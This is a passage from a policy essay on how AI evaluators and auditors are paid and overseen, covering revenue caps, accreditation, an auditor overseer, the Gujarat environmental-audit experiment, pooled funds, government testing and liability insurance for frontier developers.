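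An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, which breaches both limits. It would need seven equal clients to stay within 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. Even if all six signatories of the White House Accord hired the same evaluator and paid it equally, each would supply almost 17%. If an evaluator dropped one of five equal clients, the remaining four would supply 25% each. According to the FRC's *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard* (2024), small British audit firms warned of such a "downward spiral" when the regulator proposed adding together the fees from companies under one owner, but the regulator kept the rule.

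Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. A 25% cap would let the five-client evaluator operate but would do little to keep it honest. In the earlier model's starting case, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would drive away more than eight equal clients. A firm with equal clients needs at least eleven of them to meet a 10% cap, seven to meet a 15% cap and four to meet a 25% cap. A cap high enough for frontier evaluators would therefore mainly prevent extreme cases, such as an evaluator that depends on one developer for its income.

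Larger firms with other work could meet the lower caps. If five developers pay £1m each, an evaluator needs about £1.7m of other income to bring each down to 15%, and more than £5m to bring each below 10%. It could earn this by testing ordinary products like SortWell. A big accounting firm would easily meet either cap. Arthur Andersen would have met them too, but its partner in charge of Enron's audit still depended on that client. IESBA therefore treats heavy dependence by one partner or office as a separate threat, and suggests that one client's fees should not significantly influence a partner's pay. AI rules should include similar provisions, because otherwise a cap will favour large firms without protecting the people who write their reports.

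The remaining option is an exemption. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Realpoint LLC* (2008) let a small rating agency exceed the 10% limit for about six months if it disclosed that it was doing so. The SEC wanted more competition, and Realpoint expected the client's share of its revenue to fall to about 7.5% that year. In 2011 the SEC gave Kroll, another small agency, until January 2013 to comply, on the condition that it also adopt internal controls for this conflict. Both exemptions were meant to give growing firms time to meet the limit. An evaluator of frontier models might need a permanent exemption, because there may be too few developers for it to meet the limit by adding clients.

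Exemptions also depend on applicants reporting their figures honestly. Kroll, then called LACE and under different owners and managers, obtained an exemption in 2008. The SEC later found that LACE had materially misstated the revenue from its largest customer when it applied.

IESBA's fee rules offer a better model for AI. When a listed client exceeds 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five years the firm must give up the client, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest, for example because no other firm is suitable. For an evaluator with five clients and *a* at 0.4, honesty becomes profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 8%. An outside review could plausibly raise that chance from 5% to above 8%. The main drawback is that the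 developer would have to give the reviewer access to its secrets too.

Any cap on the share of revenue from one client gives firms a reason to manipulate their accounts. In 2017 a single client supplied 13.9% of the revenue of Egan-Jones, a rating agency that sold ratings to clients as well as to investors. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022) found that the agency had no proper basis for recording a $538,000 liability for "excess revenue refundable", exactly the amount above the 10% cap. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 more ratings for the client in early 2018. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

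A client can also exert pressure without exceeding a revenue cap. The same order describes another client that threatened to leave Egan-Jones over a late rating and then complained that the rating was too low. The agency's founder promised the client a quick result and voted on the rating himself. A second committee, with different analysts, raised the rating by one notch, although the client had sent no written evidence. The SEC did not accuse Egan-Jones of exceeding the revenue cap with this client, but it found that the founder had broken a rule separating sales from ratings. AI assurance firms could adopt such a rule, although a firm of 15 people would struggle to keep the two jobs apart.

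A developer that owns several companies could split its payments among them. ICAEW's *elevating ethical standards* explains that such fees are added together because one owner could replace the auditor at every company it controls. Free computing is harder to count than fees, and access has no price. METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic would comply with any revenue cap, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

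### Who checks the checker?

Suppose a private laboratory tests SortWell, and UKAS accredits the laboratory after examining its staff, methods and safeguards for impartiality. Accreditation bodies from other countries review UKAS under international agreements, and the British government can withdraw UKAS's status as the national body. Of all these organisations, only the laboratory needs to test SortWell.

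Accreditation can recreate the payment conflict, because accreditation bodies charge the firms they accredit. The conflict is milder in Britain, where UKAS is the only national accreditation body and a firm cannot easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. Firms in the US have more choice because several accreditation bodies compete there.

Each link in the chain also relies on the underlying standard. Suppose the standard requires the laboratory to test SortWell on 50 urgent messages and pass it if it misses fewer than 5%. If SortWell's true miss rate is 6%, an honest laboratory would pass it about 42% of the time, compared with 16% in the earlier test on 560 messages. UKAS could correctly confirm that the laboratory followed the standard, and foreign accreditors could correctly confirm that UKAS had checked, but their approval would make a weak test look stronger.

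Kalkar and colleagues therefore separate an evaluator's skill from the validity of its method. They point to the American nuclear regulator, whose guidance involves comparing computer predictions of reactor behaviour with experimental data. The equivalent for SortWell would be checking whether products that do well in the laboratory also miss fewer urgent messages in real surgeries. Kalkar and colleagues want universities, measurement institutes or similar bodies to carry out such studies, and want evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists. The studies would take time, and an AI product may change before they finish.

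They also propose testing evaluators with hidden cases, as some forensic laboratories do. An accreditor could send a laboratory a version of SortWell with a known fault, disguised as an ordinary job. This would reveal leniency as well as incompetence, which a paperwork inspection might miss. A frontier model would be much harder to disguise.

The lack of agreed methods limits what accreditation can do now. In the works they reviewed, Davis and colleagues found more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit evaluators only for defined kinds of work, so that approval to test AI tutors would not cover testing related to cyberattacks. They would start with requirements for expertise and quality control, and add validated methods as these become available.

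### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an overseer. The programme would certify people's basic knowledge of AI, auditing and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Firms could gain accreditation if they had enough certified staff and good quality controls. People without certificates could still do limited technical work, which would help train newcomers.

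The overseer would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. It would set standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and inspect their work. It could fine them, refer serious cases for enforcement or withdraw their accreditation. It could compete with the industry for staff by paying more than the government does. To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove them.

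An overseer would make exposure more likely and more costly. One suggested method is for a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Suppose the overseer repeats one audit in ten and detects leniency four times in five. The chance of exposure would rise from 5% to about 13%, enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency for the evaluator with five clients. With three clients, leniency would still be slightly more profitable. The overseer could repeat a larger share of frontier audits, which would be few, but developers would have to open their systems to another team each time. As with IVO licences, the overseer might also hesitate to ban one of a few capable auditors.

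The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC, Fathom and UL Solutions, an American product-testing company. They and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. They could still gain from the plan, because it also recommends that governments require audits when buying AI for high-stakes uses, and because accreditation could keep out cheaper rivals.

But several of the proposals would cost these organisations money or restrict what they can do. They would face inspections and penalties, and firms that audit would have to keep their consulting separate. The case for an overseer is also strong on its merits, because customers cannot judge an audit for themselves and inspections seem to have made financial auditors more careful.

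The accreditation programme is the weaker half. Brundage and colleagues want "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish it, which could let today's evaluators set the entry requirements for their future competitors. Putting the programme under the overseer from the start would be safer. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors from some lawsuits, partly because a developer might sue over an honest but damaging report. Protection from such suits would encourage honesty, but protection from claims by people harmed after a careless audit would reduce *L* and discourage it. The proposal would protect only auditors who followed established best practice, but if evaluators wrote that practice, they would also decide when they could be sued.

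Kalkar and colleagues want a similar overseer that carries out no evaluations itself. It would inspect randomly chosen work, high-stakes cases and credible complaints, and make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. Kalkar and colleagues too work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and extending independent checks beyond frontier companies, as they want, would enlarge the market. Random inspection is still a good idea, because a firm cannot know in advance which work will be inspected and tidy up only that.

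Some American states are passing laws on AI audits before such an overseer exists. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. They also report that California passed a version of SB 813 in September 2026, although other accounts treat the bill as having failed. In the version they describe, a state agency designates IVOs but no developer has to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Audits in Illinois could therefore become compulsory before anyone is ready to inspect them.

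### Safeguards for writing standards

An overseer that enforced a weak standard would have the same problem as an accreditor, so the people who write the standards need rules too. The simplest rule is balanced membership, which would limit the share of seats any one interest can hold. This limit would be easy to get round if consultants could call themselves independent. Limiting seats also might not limit influence, because a handful of members often write most of the text. A committee should therefore balance its editors and group leaders as well as its members, even if finding enough qualified people slows the work.

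The committee could help expose such arrangements by publishing each member's employer and recent clients, along with who proposed each change. The European standards bodies would have to drop their confidentiality rule. Some experts might speak less freely in public, and an assurance firm might be less willing to criticise its clients' products. The committee could keep its discussions private and still publish interests and written proposals. This would have little downside, and it would let outsiders see whether a certifier had asked for the clause that brought it more work.

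Funded seats on standards committees would bring in people who cannot afford to attend unpaid meetings for years. If ten half-time experts were each paid £50,000 a year, the seats would cost £500,000 a year, or about 0.05% of what AI assurance adds to the British economy. But the funder could favour agreeable groups, and a patients' representative without technical support may struggle to challenge a test method. The seats would be more useful if they came with a vote and a budget for independent advice.

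Final approval by a public body is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because it lets someone outside the industry refuse a bad text. The European Commission used that power when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. But approval can also be mostly procedural. When IESBA's fee rules went to the Public Interest Oversight Board, which is not a government body, the Board confirmed that IESBA had followed due process and given proper regard to the public interest. An approving body needs its own experts and enough independence from ministers who want the industry to grow if it is to catch a technically weak test.

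The most direct rule would prevent an organisation from both writing a standard and selling certification against it. It would force AIUC to hand over AIUC-1 or stop issuing certificates. It would be expensive for BSI, whose commercial income helps to fund its standards work, and the government or the users of standards would have to replace that money. Outside certifiers who volunteer for BSI's committees would still have influence. A cheaper compromise would copy the American heart specialists' rule for treatment guidelines. Assurance firms could explain what is practical and propose wording, but they could not vote on clauses that set which checks developers must buy or how often.

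## Would it help if someone else chose or paid the checker?

Revenue caps, cooling-off periods and inspections all leave a developer free to drop a strict checker and hire a more lenient one. A bolder reform would take away the developer's choice of checker, its control over the fee, or both. The best direct evidence on such reforms comes from a field experiment with factories in India.

### What happened in Gujarat

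Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

This system already had several of the safeguards now proposed for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees,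 so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random and, with the regulator's help, changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
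- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to some factories that had kept the old terms. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more honestly under the new ones.

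About six months after the last audits, factories under the new terms were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small breaches. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

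### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. In the earlier model, random assignment lowers *a*, because a factory can't replace an auditor it is unhappy with. Surprise visits raise *p*, and a higher fee raises *L*, because the auditor has more to lose if the regulator strikes it off.

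Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depended on one another. A flat fee does little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the auditor can take a bribe and nobody repeats the measurements.

Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check at a factory on the old terms also became more accurate at factories on those terms. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

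This uncertainty matters for AI because an overseer could repeat evaluators' tests while developers still chose and paid the evaluators. If surprise checks caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, that arrangement might be enough. Duflo and colleagues doubt that checks alone would do much, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Their reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

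### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results are a warning against relying on qualifications and written rules. Every auditor in the study was certified, yet the same firms were honest or lenient depending on the terms they worked under. A register of AI assurance professionals could have the same weakness if nobody inspects their work.

Re-measuring is harder for AI. An engineering college could use the auditor's method on the same chimney ten days later. An overseer could similarly keep a copy of the SortWell version that was tested and run it on fresh messages. But two honest tests on 560 urgent messages would often differ by more than a percentage point, so one repeat could not prove that a tester had understated the miss rate by 1.5 points. If the overseer repeated the tester's work for 20 clients, chance would typically shift the average difference by only about 0.3 points, and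 a 1.5-point bias would be obvious.

Frontier evaluators have too few clients for this to work. If an overseer repeated one audit in five, as in Gujarat, an evaluator with five clients would face about one repeat per round, so paying for accuracy would mostly reward luck. Many of their conclusions are also judgements. METR was so unsure of its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up that if a second evaluator had said 2.6 times instead of two, nobody could have told which was more accurate. Paying evaluators to agree with each other might just teach them to give the expected answer.

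Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad reports. If nobody punishes a developer or refuses its product after an honest report, better reporting may change little.

The table compares five ways to change who chooses or pays.

| Alternative | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | New bias | Are there enough providers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | Developers jointly | Reluctance to upset contributors | Few for frontier models |
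| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator or a lottery | Developer, at a fixed rate | Political pressure on who gets listed | Too few for a lottery in some specialisms |
| Customers or investors | The buyer or investor | The buyer or investor | Neglect of harm to outsiders | Probably, for ordinary products |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Political pressure and hopes of industry jobs | Only if public pay attracts experts |
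| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through its premium | Neglect of harm above the policy limit | Few insurers can model AI risks |

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m based on the paper's spending figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, rotate assessors between companies, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

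If a fund paid the assessor, a developer could no longer punish an assessor for a harsh report by withholding the next fee. The developer could still be slow to answer the assessor's questions, so the fund would also need rules on access.

The fund could itself come to depend on developers. If five companies contributed equally, each would supply 20% of its income, above the usual limits for rating agencies and accountants. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which developers support, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, developers could stop paying when they disliked the results, much as American accounting firms once refused to fund reviews of their independence. A compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would prevent this, but it would require a law.

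Staffing would be a bigger constraint than money. Five contributions of $30m would raise $150m a year, well above the £66m that the UK's AI Security Institute receives. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. A large fund might initially just bid up the salaries of the same few people.

### Assignment by a regulator

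A regulator could assign the checker and have the developer pay a fixed fee, much as Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings. This would stop opinion shopping without requiring a new fund to pay checkers.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, all doing much the same work, but a lottery among frontier evaluators might send a specialist in deception to assess biological risks. If the regulator drew only from biology specialists, it might have a pool of two or three, and each would know it would soon assess the same developer again. Even so, the developer could not reward leniency with more work.

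Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers, whose systems take months to understand, but would also give the evaluator and the developer's staff more time to become friends.

The objections to Franken's plan apply here too, since politics could influence the approved list and evaluators would not have to compete for work. Random assignment would suit products like SortWell better, because many firms could test them and an overseer could repeat some of the tests.

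### Payment by customers or investors

Customers have a reason to buy assurance because they want to know whether a product works, but few want to pay alone for a report that is also useful to other customers. Suppose a good test of SortWell costs £50,000 and is worth £5,000 to each of 40 surgeries. The test would be worth £200,000 to them together, but no surgery would buy it alone. A health service or a group of surgeries could solve this by commissioning one test for everyone.

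Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A company that uses an AI agent to make sales calls may want to know whether the agent loses orders, and care less about whether it deceives the people it calls. Investors in a developer have an even worse conflict of interest, because a bad report could reduce the value of their shares. Neither group can easily make a frontier developer open its internal systems, although a large government customer might if it refused to buy without an assessment.

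### Testing by government

Government testers don't need developers to rehire them. But public funding does not guarantee them access, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.5. A legal right to test would secure that access.

Under a 2025 US bill, the Department of Energy would have attacked AI models to find weaknesses and, where feasible, arranged outside assessments and blind tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that released a covered model without taking part would have owed at least $1m a day. Biometric Update considers this enough to hurt even the largest companies. But the minimum penalty comes to $365m a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company with $50bn in revenue, so a rich developer might decide to pay.

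Staffing also limits what public testers can do. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Public testers could concentrate on the few models that might cause a catastrophe and leave products like SortWell to private firms.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants the checker to lose money if it is wrong. In AI Frontiers, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom the developer harms. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do so. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client to a rival if it overestimated the risk. It could also monitor the developer throughout the year and require it to fix problems as a condition of cover.

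Suppose SortWell has a flaw that will lead to £400,000 of claims a year. An insurer that overlooks it and charges £100,000 will lose £300,000 a year, so it would be willing to pay £50,000 for a test that finds the flaw. A tester that wants more work from the insurer has a reason to be accurate.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that officials could do both without knowing much about AI, whereas under the IVO model they have to judge the verifiers' work.

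Insurers have paid for safety checks before. Fire insurers backed the American testing laboratory UL from 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for burnt buildings. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. This is a close parallel to AI, because pedestrians don't choose the car, but the driver's insurer pays when they are hurt. A post from the Institute for Law & AI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing a house than the owner does, because it also saves on claims from neighbouring houses.

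However, an insurer has no need to publish its assessment, even though the public needs to see it. A frank report on SortWell could help an injured patient win a claim, so the insurer might prefer to keep it private. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics have found insurers encouraging clients to hide information or go through box-ticking exercises to avoid liability. Weil proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones.

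Also, only the company that pays the claims has this incentive. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* describes a plan for a company that would sell policies while a reinsurer paid the claims. AIUC doesn't pay the claims on its policies either. A good law would let the company that bears the losses choose the evaluator.

### Why an insurer may ignore a catastrophe

An insurer loses no more than the policy limit. If a developer has £50m of cover and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing £5bn of harm, the expected harm is £50m a year, but the insurer's expected claim is only £0.5m. Preventing the catastrophe saves the insurer no more than preventing ten errors that cost £5m each.

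Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk for £5m a year. It would prevent £25m of expected harm, but the insurer would save only £0.25m, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard. The developer is liable for the rest, but if it has only £500m of its own to lose, it would save £2.5m. Their combined saving of £2.75m is less than the £5m price, so neither would want to buy the safeguard. A developer rich enough to pay the whole £5bn would have reason to buy it, but because of its liability, not its insurance.

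Weil accepts that extreme, unlikely disasters would hardly affect premiums and wants public oversight to cover them. Weil also argues that the same precautions, such as better protection against model theft or closer monitoring of AI agents, often prevent both small and large harms. In the example, if the safeguard also prevented £3m of ordinary claims a year, it would save £5.75m in total and be worth buying. This is a good argument for security measures that stop everyday attacks as well as rare ones, but a weaker one for precautions that only guard against catastrophe, such as testing whether a model could help design a new virus.

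### Missing data, exclusions and cheap premiums

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security well enough to improve it.

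Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before those industries had any record of losses. Insurers can charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward openness. Trout adds that even crude premiums, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage risky activity. Insurers could also insist on particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication.

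These replies show that insurers could sell AI cover, but not that they could tell a careful developer from a careless one of the same size. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that insurers cannot encourage good behaviour without accurate models of the risk. Compulsory insurance would create demand for good evaluations, but someone would still have to invent them.

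Trout's historical cases suggest that insurers would struggle most with risks they have not considered. Insurers did badly with the September 11 attacks and long pandemic lockdowns, which governments did not foresee either. They have been reasonably good at pricing risks they knew about, even rare ones such as nuclear accidents.

Insurers can also refuse to cover risks that worry them. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophes from compulsory policies whenever the law allows.

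Developers would still choose their insurer, and they would tend to choose a cheap one. Suppose a developer's expected claims are £10m a year and five insurers make honest estimates with a standard deviation of £3m. The lowest estimate will average about £6.5m. Choosing the lowest is like opinion shopping, except that the winning insurer pays for its mistake. Experienced insurers know that the winning estimate is likely to be too low, so they add a margin. But if most of the risk comes from a disaster with a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance of ten years without one, and an insurer that charges too little may not discover its mistake for a decade. Trout warns that insurers may also deliberately underprice a new kind of cover to win customers and collect data.

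### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Raising the limit on cover would make insurers less likely to neglect catastrophes. With £1bn of cover in the earlier example, the insurer alone would save £5m a year from the safeguard, enough to pay for it.

Trout, who works at AIUC, compares two kinds of compulsory insurance. One requires many companies to carry about $100m of cover for all sorts of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would wait for claims instead of studying the risks, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers the other kind, which requires only the few most advanced developers to carry $2bn or more of cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. It also bars them from using their own subsidiaries or financially weak insurers.

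However, such a policy would be hard to find. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of perhaps 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. The market for cover above about $500m would probably fail.

Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or that the government force insurers to share the risk. American nuclear power has examples of both. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so rivals cannot take its customers after it has paid to make them safer.

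In a mutual, developers would own their checker, which looks like a step backwards, but they would also pay for one another's failures, unlike the accounting firms that reviewed one another before 2002. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related scheme in which every developer would be liable for a share of any catastrophe one of them caused. This would give rivals a reason to monitor each other and might lead them to form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

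A single insurer could also bring back the conflict over standards. Courts often decide whether a developer was careless by comparing it with the rest of the industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore reduce its claims by keeping common practice undemanding, and Trout acknowledges that such an insurer might oppose efforts to improve that practice. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

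Trout's proposal would not obviously bring AIUC much business, since a mutual or a forced pool would sell the cover. It also could not cover every disaster, because some are too large for any insurer. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. For AI disasters, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bonds whose buyers would lose money if a defined catastrophe happened. Both would provide more money than ordinary insurers can, but someone would still have to judge how risky each developer is.

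### Progress by the end of 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed most of these payment models but did not recommend any. They thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention, called for research because there was so little evidence, and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. They also asked governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Weil and Trout are among the co-authors.

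Some of the progress since then has come from checkers working without payment. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot with OpenAI, though both developers still decided who got access. The SAFE AI Act would let the government decide instead, but it is only a discussion draft. Weil says the FRONTIER Act could be amended to connect its verifiers to insurance, but Congress has not passed that bill either.

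The arrangements that governments have put in place mostly still let developers choose and pay their checkers, as Connecticut's pilot does. Under the White House Accord, six of the largest AI companies are due to hire their own auditors by 31 December 2026, the same day as Brundage and colleagues' deadline.
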